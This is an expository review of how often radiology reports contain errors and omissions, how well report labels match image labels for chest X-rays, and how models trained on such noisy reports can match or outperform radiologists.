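Language models have made it practical to search for such mistakes in large numbers of reports. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR, with 250 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. One language model extracted the findings and impression, a stronger one looked for clear contradictions within the text, and a third step rechecked each suspected contradiction. The models flagged 88 reports. Physicians and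 radiologists reviewed these and confirmed an error in 14, or 1.4% of the 1,000.

The same method found even fewer errors in chest X-ray collections, with two in 300 CheXpert reports and two in 300 reports from the Indiana collection, about 0.7% in each. With counts this small, the true rate could easily be 2%.

Some of the errors that Kim and colleagues found are serious. One chest X-ray report placed a catheter tip 3 cm below the carina, which fits the SVC, the large vein that enters the heart from above. But the report named the IVC, which enters from below. Another report had "bilateral pleural effusions" in one section and ruled them out in the next. A report on a newborn's brain ultrasound put a calcified blood vessel on the right in the findings and on the left in the impression.

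These rates are lower bounds. Kim and colleagues did not count typing errors or candidate errors that they could not confirm from the images. Nobody read the unflagged reports, so the rates also exclude errors that the models missed.

A study from Guangzhou, China, found about ten times as many errors, or about 15 for every 100 reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real emergency reports, half of them for CT scans, and senior radiologists confirmed 117 errors.

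Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Shen and colleagues included errors in spelling, punctuation, dates and units, and Chinese typing software makes it easy to choose the wrong character with the right sound. They also counted findings that the radiologist described but left out of the impression, such as thickened sinus lining on a head scan whose impression was "Normal study". Kim and colleagues told their models to ignore disagreements about what belongs in the impression because they considered these matters of judgement. Leaving out the sinus finding is close to a difference in style, since many radiologists would not mention it in the impression for a patient with a head injury.

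Error counts also depend on whether the reports have been reviewed. Shen and colleagues call their 800 reports unverified in the methods section but verified in the abstract. They compared the model's output with the "final reviewed versions", so the 800 were most likely drafts. If so, a senior radiologist would have corrected some of the 117 errors before the reports reached the archive.

In an earlier stage of the same study, radiologists proofread 100 reports in which the researchers had planted 64 errors. Two residents found about half of them, and the more senior radiologists found between 69% and 94%.

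### The MAIRA-X reader study

Sharma and colleagues ran the most detailed recent study of errors in chest X-ray reports to test MAIRA-X. Radiologists reviewed the original reports as well as the AI's, so the study also covers radiologists' own errors and is the source of their 15% figure.

The team selected 600 studies done in 2023 at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, in two sets of 300. The first set matched the patients for whom the hospital planned to use the model, who were in intensive care, the emergency department and the wards. Only 62 patients in this set had a line or tube, such as a catheter in a large vein or a breathing tube. Every patient in the second set had at least one, and the team chose some studies to include rare or misplaced devices.

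The nine reviewers were six seniors with 5 to 29 years of experience and three third-year residents. Two seniors and one resident reviewed each report, without knowing whether a radiologist or the model had written it. They saw the X-rays, any previous X-rays, and the report split into sentences. Leaving style aside, they could correct or delete sentences or add missing ones, and they marked each error as critical or minor.

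For 39 studies at least one review was missing or invalid, so the results cover 561 studies. With three reviews each, that makes 1,683 reviews of original reports and the same number for the AI reports:

| | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reviews asking for no change | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Reviews finding an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
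| Reviews correcting a sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reviews finding a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Critical errors after senior consensus | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The original reports did better than the model's on every measure. The gap was smallest when counted by sentence, partly because most sentences in any report are uncontroversial and partly because a sentence count excludes missing sentences. The model's main weakness was leaving things out, which is also the most common failing of radiologists.

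The reviewers often disagreed. They flagged 302 sentences or omissions in the original reports, and 258 of these (85%) were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. Only nine were flagged by all three. In the AI reports, 80% of the flagged items were flagged by only one reviewer. When two reviewers changed the same sentence, they sometimes changed it in different ways. For example, one AI report placed the tip of a catheter in the large vein above the heart. One reviewer changed the location to a vein on the right side, another described the catheter as looping up into the neck, and the third accepted the sentence.

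Sharma and colleagues measured agreement on the overall scores with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all reviewers rank the reports in the same order. They obtained 0.44, which they call moderate, but with only three reviewers W averages about 0.33 even if their scores are unrelated. A W of 0.44 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16 between pairs of reviewers.

Some of the disagreement was probably about style. One original report described a patient's old granulomas, normal heart and surgical wires. One reviewer added a healed fracture of the upper arm, another added "No free air under the diaphragm", and the third made no changes. Both additions counted as errors in the original report, though many radiologists would consider them optional.

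An objection raised by only one reviewer can still be correct, however. Another original report described a moderate pneumothorax, and two reviewers accepted it. The third noticed that the edge of the heart was slightly flattened, which can mean that the trapped air is under pressure, a dangerous condition that needs immediate treatment. The senior radiologists later confirmed this as a critical error, which a majority vote among the original three reviewers would have missed.

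The three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which any reviewer had flagged a critical error and decided by majority whether it was one. This cut the critical error rate from 3.0% to 1.2% for original reports and from 4.6% to 3.1% for AI reports. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, but the AI's rate went from one and a half times the radiologists' to two and a half times. More of the objections to the original reports turned out to be differences of opinion. Adjudication could only remove errors, because nobody looked for ones that all three reviewers had missed. The three senior radiologists had also taken part in the first round, so they may have been judging some of their own objections.

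The 15% figure is the share of reviews of original reports in which the reviewer requested any change (15.4%), although Sharma and colleagues describe it as the share of reports containing at least one error. Reviewers requested changes in about 259 reviews, which could have covered anywhere from 15% to 46% of the 561 reports, depending on how many of those reviews concerned the same report.

The stricter rule gives a much lower number. Two or more of the three reviewers objected to the same sentence or omission only 44 times, so at most 8% of the original reports had such an error. There were 17 of these errors among the 300 studies chosen to match ordinary patients (about 6%) and 27 among those chosen for their lines and tubes (nearly 10%). The choice of which error rate to quote matters more than the difference between the radiologists and the AI.

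There are several other reasons not to treat the 15% as a general rate. Half the cases were chosen to be difficult, and both the radiologists and the model did worse on them. All the patients were in hospital or in the emergency department, and outpatient X-rays, which are more often normal, would presumably need fewer corrections. The reviewers knew they were looking for errors, and they graded most of what they found as minor. GPT-4o had presumably cleaned the reports they read, as it had the training data, so a few of the errors may have come from the software and not the radiologist.

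The estimate could also be too low. All nine reviewers worked at the hospital that produced the reports, so they were unlikely to object to something that everyone there leaves out. They also had only the X-rays, so a report that missed a tumour passed if the tumour was invisible on the X-ray or all three of the report's reviewers overlooked it. Finding such errors takes a CT scan or a later diagnosis.

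### Differences in skill

If some radiologists make many more errors than others, an average error rate hides a mixture of good and bad reports. It seems obvious that some do, but good evidence on how much error rates vary between radiologists is hard to find.

Studies differ on whether residents' discrepancy rates fall with experience. In Pondicherry, the rate fell from 18% for first-year residents to 11% in the second year and 7% in the third. This suggests an effect of training, but the yearly counts add up to only 152 of the 175 discrepancies, so the true trend is uncertain. In Nottingham, the rate was 12.7% for the most junior residents and 14.4% for the most senior, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 11 residents took part, with two in each of the middle grades, so one unusually good or bad resident could have hidden a real effect. Dean and colleagues also suggest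 that senior residents may get more complex scans and may be more willing to commit to a definite reading, which gives the consultant more to disagree with.

Two radiologists may be equally good at telling a normal lung from an abnormal one but differ in how much evidence they want before they write "pneumonia". The one who wants more evidence will miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms. Comparing them only on missed cases makes that radiologist seem less skilled.

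Here is an invented example. Three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays from similar patients, and in each group 100 patients really have pneumonia.

| | Diagnoses of pneumonia | Correct | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Radiologist B | 90 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Radiologist C | 140 | 65 | 75 | 35 |

A and B may well be equally skilled. A diagnoses pneumonia more readily than B, so A catches ten more cases but raises 20 more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how the harm of missing a pneumonia compares with the harm of giving someone unnecessary antibiotics. C diagnoses pneumonia more often than A or B but still misses more cases. Diagnosing pneumonia more readily can only reduce the number of missed cases, so C must be worse at telling which patients have it.

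To use this test on real radiologists, researchers need comparable patients, ideally assigned to radiologists more or less at random, and a way to find missed cases, such as tracking patients who return a few days later with an obvious pneumonia. The overnight studies in Greifswald, Pondicherry and Nottingham had neither. Vijayakumar and colleagues counted undercalls and overcalls separately, which is half of what is required, but did not break them down by year of training. Their third-year residents may have become better at reading scans or learned where their seniors set the threshold, and either would produce fewer discrepancies.

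The Mayo Clinic study gives some evidence that thresholds change with experience. Its resident reviewers tended to mark more errors as critical than the senior reviewers did, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the residents were less confident about dismissing borderline findings. This difference in judgement about what matters would exist even if residents and seniors noticed the same things.

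Brady thinks it "far-fetched" to blame all errors on bad radiologists, because discrepancy rates have stayed high for some 60 years across every type of scan and every specialty. He cites a study from Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had reported half of the scans themselves. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports on 26% of scans and with their own earlier reports on 32%.

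## How far reports match what the images show

A report can be free of errors and still describe its image poorly. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever, whose doctor asked about pneumonia. In the findings, the radiologist described bulky, abnormal contours in the centre of the chest, unchanged and compatible with the known lymphoma. The whole impression is "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", where consolidation means lung tissue in which fluid, pus or blood has replaced the air.

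The impression answers the doctor's question and leaves out what the doctor already knew, as a good impression should. But anyone who took it as a description of the X-ray would think the chest was normal. The software that labels the public collection wrongly listed the patient as having pneumonia, apparently because it mishandled the "no".

### What radiologists leave out and what they add

The doctor's request strongly affects which normal findings a radiologist mentions. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen et al., 2023) examined MIMIC-CXR reports in which the radiologist neither diagnosed nor suspected a given condition, and counted how often the report explicitly ruled it out. For pneumothorax, the rate was 42.7% when the request mentioned the condition and 9.1% when it did not. The rates were 25.0% and 8.9% for pneumonia, and 14.0% and 0.3% for fractures. An enlarged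 heart was the only condition with no clear difference. Two identical normal X-rays can therefore have different reports, both correct, and a model that receives only the image lacks the information to choose between them.

Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. By a rough keyword count, 52.6% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports refer to earlier examinations and 10.5% contain a recommendation, such as to get a further scan.

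Reports leave out some findings more often than others. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) covers about 4,400 knee MRI reports. Radiologists commented on the medial meniscus, a pad of cartilage that often tears, in 94% of them, but on synovitis (inflammation of the joint lining) in only 14%. Specialists separately labelled 58 studies and found synovitis in 27. Those 58 knees may have been unusually abnormal, but synovitis is probably still more common than the reports suggest.

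### Labelling the image and the report separately

To measure how well reports match images, researchers have some radiologists look at the images and others read only the reports, and both groups mark which findings are present. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this for 1,000 chest X-rays, most of them abnormal, in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*. The image group marked a medical device or foreign body on 186 X-rays, and the report group marked one on 81. Nearly all of the 81 were among the 186, so the reports were accurate about the devices they mentioned but left out more than half of those the image group found.

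Two radiologists then reviewed a selection of the disagreements and found that outright errors were rare. In most cases, the radiologist who wrote the report had left out things that needed no action, such as catheters, unchanged findings and age-related wear in the spine.

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, ran a similar comparison on the 500 test studies in Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists looked at each image without the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote became the image label. Another radiologist read only the impressions. If an impression did not mention a condition, the team counted that condition as absent.

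They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two radiologists who each mark a finding on 20% of X-rays would agree on 68% of all X-rays by chance alone (4% that both mark and 64% that neither marks). If they agree on 84%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5.

The average kappa between image labels and report labels was 0.31 when every uncertain statement in a report counted as a mismatch and 0.43 when it counted as a match. Agreement was best for tubes and other devices (0.74) and pleural effusion (0.51–0.61), and weaker for an enlarged heart (0.29–0.34). Atelectasis had a wide range, from about zero to 0.46, because radiologists often hedge about it.

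Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. The radiologist who read the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, while those who looked at the images marked everything that applied. A report of an enlarged heart therefore did not count as a report of an "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a broader category that includes the heart. That category had a kappa near zero, and leaving it out raises the average to about 0.36–0.48. The radiologist who read the reports also had no access to the findings section, which might have mentioned the heart.

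The remaining mismatches were of two kinds. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers marked an enlarged heart and the report reader did not. Many of these patients were in intensive care, where radiologists see a new X-ray every day or so and often don't mention the heart unless it has changed. In 65 studies the report reader marked a pleural effusion and the image readers did not, and in 49 the same was true of oedema. These reports often included phrases such as "trace residual" or "nearly resolved". A radiologist who knows the patient had a large effusion last week will recognise slight blunting at the base of the lung as the last of it, but someone without that history may well call the blunting normal.

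*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes a newer check on CheXpert that used the findings as well as the impression. When at least one of two radiologists saw an enlarged heart, the original report did not mention it in 43.8% of cases. This count is generous because it includes borderline hearts that only one radiologist considered enlarged. Still, reading the full report clearly doesn't close the gap between reports and images.

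### The Cambridge study

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, used 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or any history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images. The table gives kappa for the four findings common enough to analyse. This version of kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between "present" and "absent" than to one between "present" and "uncertain".

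| Finding | Two readers, same image | Two readers, same report | Settled image labels against report labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

The high agreement on reports is weak evidence that they match the images. Two people who read the same sentence about consolidation will usually agree on what it means, but the sentence records only one radiologist's interpretation of the X-ray. A fair comparison would need two radiologists to report each X-ray independently, both with the patient's history.

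The more useful comparison is between the first and last columns. For lung opacity, the reports matched the image labels about as well as two radiologists looking at the same image matched each other. For atelectasis, the reports did slightly better. Much of the apparent gap between reports and images may therefore be disagreement between radiologists, which would exist even if reports left nothing out.

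The atelectasis figures are especially sensitive to who read the images. One image reader marked atelectasis on 44 X-rays and the other on 165. The settled labels have the same counts of present, uncertain and absent as the second reader's, so the senior radiologist probably sided with that reader every time. Against these labels, the reports missed 75% of the atelectasis. If the senior radiologist had sided with the first reader, the image labels would have included fewer cases than the reports, which had 58 or 68 depending on who read them.

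For consolidation, however, the image readers agreed with each other much better than with the reports. Of 148 reports that one reader marked as positive for consolidation, 93 (63%) were for X-rays without a positive image label. The senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements thought many came from the missing history. "Consolidation" is more specific than "opacity", and a radiologist who doesn't know the history may choose the vaguer word.

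Fytas and colleagues also had 735 MIMIC-CXR X-rays labelled in the same way, except that no senior radiologist settled the disagreements. Instead, they counted a finding as present if either image reader marked it. Agreement with the findings sections was 0.45 for effusion, 0.21 for opacity, 0.17 for atelectasis and 0.08 for consolidation. It was lower for the impressions. Even the findings and impression of the same report agreed only weakly, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.45.

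Heart size shows how far the mismatch depends on local convention. These are the numbers of X-rays marked as showing an enlarged heart:

| X-rays | Marked from the image | Marked from the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the 2019 study | 121 | 37 |
| 650 from Cambridge | 153 by one reader, 21 by the other | 19 and 17 |
| 735 from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 27 and 9 | 188 in the findings, 101 in the impressions |

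In the first two rows the reports appear to leave out enlarged hearts, though in Cambridge this is true only by one reader's standard. In Boston the reports contain many more enlarged hearts than the image readers saw. Those readers were also from Cambridge, so the two hospitals probably apply different thresholds. Many hospital X-rays are taken from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger than it is, and some radiologists are reluctant to call a heart enlarged on such an image. The gap was even larger for oedema, which the Boston radiologists reported in the findings of 106 studies, while one Cambridge reader marked it on seven and the other on three. Here the Boston radiologists' knowledge of the patients probably mattered more, since radiologists more readily read a hazy lung as oedema when the patient has a history of heart failure.

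### How the choice of labels changes the ranking of models

Fytas and colleagues then tested more than 30 AI models against both sets of Cambridge labels. These models estimate the probability of each finding and do not write reports, but anyone who scores a report-generation model faces the same choice of standard. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

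For pleural effusion, the models ranked almost the same on the report labels as on the image labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. Among the ten vision-language models that the team had fine-tuned on Cambridge data, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.21.

The models' atelectasis scores were close together. On the image labels, the first-ranked model scored 0.77 and the ninth 0.73, with overlapping margins of error. Small random differences could reorder the models even if the labels stayed the same.

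For consolidation, the best model on the image labels came from the company JF Healthcare and had been trained on Stanford X-rays. Its AUC was 0.90 on the image labels but 0.77 on the report labels, where it fell to 13th. All 12 models that overtook it had been trained further on about 13,000 Cambridge X-rays, with labels that software extracted from the reports. They could have learned from these what Cambridge radiologists call consolidation, which was an advantage on the report labels.

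Models that learned from report labels can still agree better with image labels than with report labels. For effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the ten models fine-tuned on labels from its reports scored 0.92–0.94 against the image labels and 0.82–0.86 against the report labels. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because Fytas and colleagues left out uncertain cases. The image readers marked more cases as uncertain, so the image test probably excluded more of the difficult ones.

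### Which is the better standard?

Jain and colleagues treat the image labels as the truth and the report as a flawed substitute. With image labels, every X-ray is checked for the same findings, whatever the referring doctor asked and whatever the last report mentioned. This matters most for findings that radiologists routinely leave out of reports, such as devices, old fractures and mildly enlarged hearts in intensive care patients.

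Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict the image labels from the report text. On average, its labels agreed with those of the image readers better than the labels of a radiologist reading the same impressions did. The difference was 0.12 to 0.21 in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed findings and false alarms. Some of what a report leaves out must therefore be predictable from the rest of it.

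The case for taking labels from reports is partly practical. Labelling images by hand is slow, whereas large language models can now extract labels from reports at scale without custom training for each task (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, 2025). Extraction is also no longer the main source of error. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), labels that GPT-5.4 extracted from chest CT reports had an average F1 score of 95.1% against a radiologist's reading of the same text. But the paper warns that these labels do not represent what is on the images, and a better model can't recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

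The other argument for reports is that the radiologist had clinical information as well as the images. This information seems to improve accuracy, though by varying amounts. *Radiology reporting*, a review, cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain X-rays twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read CT scans of 84 people, 64 of whom had cancer. With clinical information, their accuracy in finding the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87%, and the least experienced reader gained most. In both experiments, the radiologists read the images without the information first, so practice or memory may explain some of the gain. For chest X-rays, the patient's history probably affects which findings a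 radiologist mentions and what they call them more than whether they see them.

*Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) draws on more than 5,000 brain MRI reports and concludes that reports are very accurate for labelling scans as normal or abnormal, but with more caveats for more specific labels. This may not hold for chest X-rays, because in the 2019 study the image readers and report readers disagreed about whether the X-ray was abnormal in 433 of 1,000 cases.

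Fytas and colleagues reasonably decline to call either source superior, because image labels record what a radiologist can see on the X-ray alone and report labels record an interpretation meant to guide care. For report-generation models, though, the better source can depend on what the model receives. Image labels are the fairer test of a model that receives only the current image, since it has no information about an effusion seen last week. MAIRA-X also receives the previous image and report, so it could correctly write that a trace of effusion remains, which radiologists who saw only the new X-ray might mark as a false alarm. The fairest judges of such a model would be radiologists who have the same information as the model and answer the same questions about every X-ray.

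## What a model can learn from varied and faulty reports

A model trained on radiology reports learns to predict what a radiologist would write about an X-ray, which is not always what the X-ray shows. If the radiologists who wrote the reports mentioned nine effusions in ten, the best prediction is that the next effusion has a 90% chance of being mentioned. The model could then miss one effusion in ten or none, depending on how it turns that probability into text and why some radiologists left effusions out.

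### The chance of a mention

Take a large group of chest X-rays that look alike to a model, and a single finding, pleural effusion. Four numbers determine how often the reports on these X-rays mention an effusion:

- *p* is the share of the patients who really have one.
- *m* is the miss rate, or how often a radiologist overlooks an effusion that is there.
- *f* is the false-report rate, or how often a radiologist sees an effusion that is not there.
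- *t* is the share of authors who leave the finding out by habit, even when they see it.

The chance that a report mentions an effusion is then:

> (1 − t) × [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f]

The term in square brackets is the chance that a radiologist thinks there is an effusion, rightly or wrongly. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives the chance that the radiologist thinks so and writes it down.

Training moves the model's predicted probability of a finding being mentioned towards the share of similar X-rays whose reports mention it. If 90 of 100 similar X-rays have reports that mention an effusion, the model's total penalty is lowest when it predicts a 90% chance of a mention. Predicting 99% would reduce the penalty a little on those 90 reports and increase it a lot on the other ten.

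The model can't determine *p* from the reports alone. A mention rate of 45% could mean that half the patients have an effusion and radiologists miss a tenth of them, or that all the patients have one, radiologists miss a tenth, and half of the radiologists who see one leave it out of the report.

The formula assumes unlimited reports, a model that fits them perfectly, and only one finding at a time. It also treats every effusion in the group as equally easy to miss, which is probably the least realistic assumption.

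### Copying one radiologist or following the majority

A language model can turn its probabilities into text by sampling, which means choosing each option as often as its probability suggests. It can also take the likeliest option every time. The table shows what happens to 100 patients who all have an effusion (p = 1):

| Miss rate (m) | Authors who omit it by habit (t) | Chance of a mention | Left out by a model that samples | Left out by a model that takes the likelier option |
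|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 20 | 0 |

If radiologists miss 10% of effusions, a model that samples will also miss 10%. A model that takes the likelier option will report every effusion, because a mention is always likelier than silence, so it will do better than any radiologist in the archive. Similarly, if radiologists report a non-existent effusion on 5% of normal X-rays, a model that samples will do so at the same rate, while a model that takes the likelier option will report none.

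With a miss rate of 0.6, the same rule makes the model miss more effusions than radiologists do. Most radiologists overlook the effusion, so the model never mentions it, even in the 40 cases that radiologists would have caught. Random errors can therefore average out, but not errors that most radiologists share.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this. A model that perfectly fits the pooled work of several experts behaves like their average, so if it samples its outputs, it can never outperform the best of them. If it always picks the most likely option instead, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which can outperform every expert. They proved that this happens with a single expert who makes random mistakes, and with a group of experts who are each good at a different part of the problem.

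Researchers tested the theory on chess by training each model only on online games between players rated below a set limit. When the limit was 1000 or 1300, the model reached a rating of about 1500, but only if it nearly always played the most likely move. When the limit was 1500, the model did not outperform the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while players closer to 1500 choose more similar moves. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and found that it shrank as the rating limit rose. In radiology, a vote can likewise cancel out a slip that few colleagues would repeat, but it can't recover a finding that a whole department tends to overlook.

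### Omission by habit

The third row of the table combines the effects of style and error. Any given effusion is seen by 80% of radiologists, but 40% of authors leave small effusions out of their reports, so the chance of a mention is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A model that picks the more likely option would therefore omit an effusion that most readers saw. If the model's input specified an author who always mentions effusions, the chance would be 0.8 and the model would report every one.

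Habitual omission also makes a model less likely to report doubtful findings. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of effusions and falsely report one in 5% of patients without them. If nobody omits effusions by habit, a model that chooses the more likely of reporting or not reporting an effusion will report one when the patient has at least a 53% chance of having it. If 30% of radiologists habitually omit effusions, that threshold rises to 78%. The model then behaves like a radiologist who requires more evidence before writing "effusion", even if no radiologist in the archive is that cautious.

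As long as radiologists mention effusions more often when they are present than when they are not, the chance of a mention rises with *p*, so the model's probabilities still rank the X-rays correctly. A developer who could lower the threshold from 50% to, say, 30% would get many of the missing effusions back.

In the Cambridge comparison of images and reports, Fytas and colleagues counted 794 findings, across 12 conditions, that their image readers had marked as present. For 469 of these (59%), the label from the report was negative, which presumably includes findings that the report did not mention. Taken at face value, the average chance of a mention was at most 41%, so a model that chose the likelier option would leave out a finding with an average chance of being mentioned. The true chance is probably higher, since the image readers often disagreed with each other and some of the 794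 findings may not have been there. The chance also varied widely between conditions.

*Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) attributes some of a model's limits to radiologists leaving out visible findings that they consider irrelevant to the patient. However, the model was small and received only one frontal image, so these omissions are one of several possible reasons for its low scores.

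Even harmless differences in wording can make a model leave out a finding when it writes one word at a time. Suppose that for some X-ray, 25% of radiologists would write "Small left effusion", 20% "Trace left fluid", 15% "Blunted left angle" and 40% "No effusion". Although 60% would report fluid or a sign of it, the most likely first word is "No", so a model that always picks the most likely word would report no effusion. Picking the most likely whole phrase would give the same result. The model has learned the right probabilities, and the error arises only when it writes the report.

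### What it costs not to know the author

Different habits also make reports harder to predict. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The lowest average prediction loss any model can reach on a set of reports is the entropy of the reports given the images, written H(report | image).

The chain rule for entropy says that the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus the uncertainty about the other once the first is known. The rule works in either order, so for a report and its author:

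> H(report | image) + H(author | image, report) = H(author | image) + H(report | image, author)

Moving one term across gives:

> H(report | image) = H(report | image, author) + [H(author | image) − H(author | image, report)]

The part in square brackets is how much a report reveals about its author. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the text gives no clue to the author. Withholding the author's name from a model therefore raises its minimum loss by exactly this amount.

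In the example with *t* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, the chance of a mention is 0.48, which has an entropy of 1.00 bits. If the model knows the author, the 40% who never mention effusions add no entropy. The other 60% mention them with a chance of 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average is then 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43 bits, so more than half of the uncertainty came from not knowing the author.

A real model probably recovers some of this as it writes. Once a report has begun with "LUNGS:" in capitals, the rest of the author's style is easier to guess. MAIRA-X also receives the previous report, which may come from the same radiologist or at least the same department.

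A higher minimum loss does not necessarily mean a less accurate model. Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, found an example in MIMIC-CXR. Of 122,500 training reports, 11.9% had a findings section that appeared word for word in at least one other report. One of these findings sections occurred 25 times, followed by the impression "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary disease" or "No evidence of acute disease" in nearly equal numbers. No model can predict which wording the radiologist chose, so the choice adds nearly one bit of loss, though it makes no difference to the patient.

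Another duplicated findings section, describing a normal chest, occurred 1,033 times with 34 different impressions. The most common was "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", but one mentioned improving atelectasis and shrinking effusions, which the findings had ruled out. A model that picks the most likely impression would avoid this mistake, so the majority vote does work on real reports. But Trienes and colleagues warn that learning such a vote might also make a model insensitive to a findings section that differs slightly from the common one and needs a different impression.

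### Choosing what goes into the impression

Trienes and colleagues studied models that write the impression from the radiologist's findings. This task is useful for studying omission by habit because it involves no images. The model only has to select from and summarise the written findings, so overlooked abnormalities can't explain the differences.

Four models generated impressions for 100 MIMIC-CXR reports. Six senior medical students marked every difference between the models' impressions and the radiologist's. Three of the students judged each report, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

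| Difference from the radiologist's impression | Share of impressions, across the four models |
|---|---|
| None | 14–22% |
| Left out a finding or interpretation | 43–52% |
| Added a finding or interpretation | 44–57% |
| Gave a different location for the same finding | 5–8% |
| Gave a different severity for the same finding | 6–9% |
| Contradicted the radiologist | 0–3% |

When a model and a radiologist mentioned the same finding, they usually described it the same way. They differed mostly on which findings to mention.

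Trienes and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that radiologists choose what to include using information that the models did not receive, such as the patient's history, earlier scans and the doctor's question. When the researchers retrained the models with the report's background section included, nearly all the scores of the models that write their own text improved. The other explanation is inconsistency in the archive, such as the duplicated findings. The researchers did not test how much each contributes. What looks like a radiologist's habit may therefore be a sensible response to information the model was not given.

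Some of the differences could not be predicted from the findings. Between 16% and 19% of the models' impressions left out a message or recommendation from the radiologist, such as a note that someone had phoned the treating doctor. Some models had learned that impressions often contain such notes and made them up. One generated impression ended with a note that the referring physician "was paged at 4:45 p.m."

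The students had only the radiologist's impression for comparison, so they counted an added finding as an error even if it was true and relevant. An automatic check suggested that 23–29% of the additions contradicted the findings section, so most of the additions may have been differences in judgement. The models were also much smaller than current ones, and a newer model would probably invent fewer phone calls. But a larger model would not help with choices that depend on information the model doesn't have.

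### Networks that outdid their labellers

The idea that a model can be more accurate than its training labels comes from image classification, where researchers can corrupt correct labels on purpose and measure the effect. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues did this in *Who Said What* (2017) with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network trained on 50,000 correctly labelled digits misread 1.01% of the test digits. The error rate rose to 2.29% when they changed half of the training labels to random wrong digits, and to 8.23% when they changed 80%. Even then, the network was right about 92% of the time, although only 20% of its training labels were correct.

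This is possible because the wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits. A "7" kept its correct label 20% of the time and received each wrong one about 9% of the time, so the correct label was still the most common. Guan and colleagues write that the network can beat its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went further and got more than 90% accuracy on the digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. When the errors favoured particular wrong digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, and then it collapsed.

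Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy if errors are evenly spread and their rate is below (K − 1)/K for K categories. With two categories, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", the limit is one half. The table above has the same threshold because a vote between two options fails once the wrong one is more common.

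A network still needs more labels when some of them are wrong. Guan and colleagues estimated that 60,000 digit labels that are right 20% of the time contain as much information as about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. By the same calculation, if a finding is present on half the images, a yes/no label that is wrong 10% of the time contains about half as much information as a correct one, and a label that is wrong 40% of the time contains about 3% as much. Millions of reports can make up for a 10% error rate on a common finding, but they may not be enough for a rare finding that radiologists often miss.

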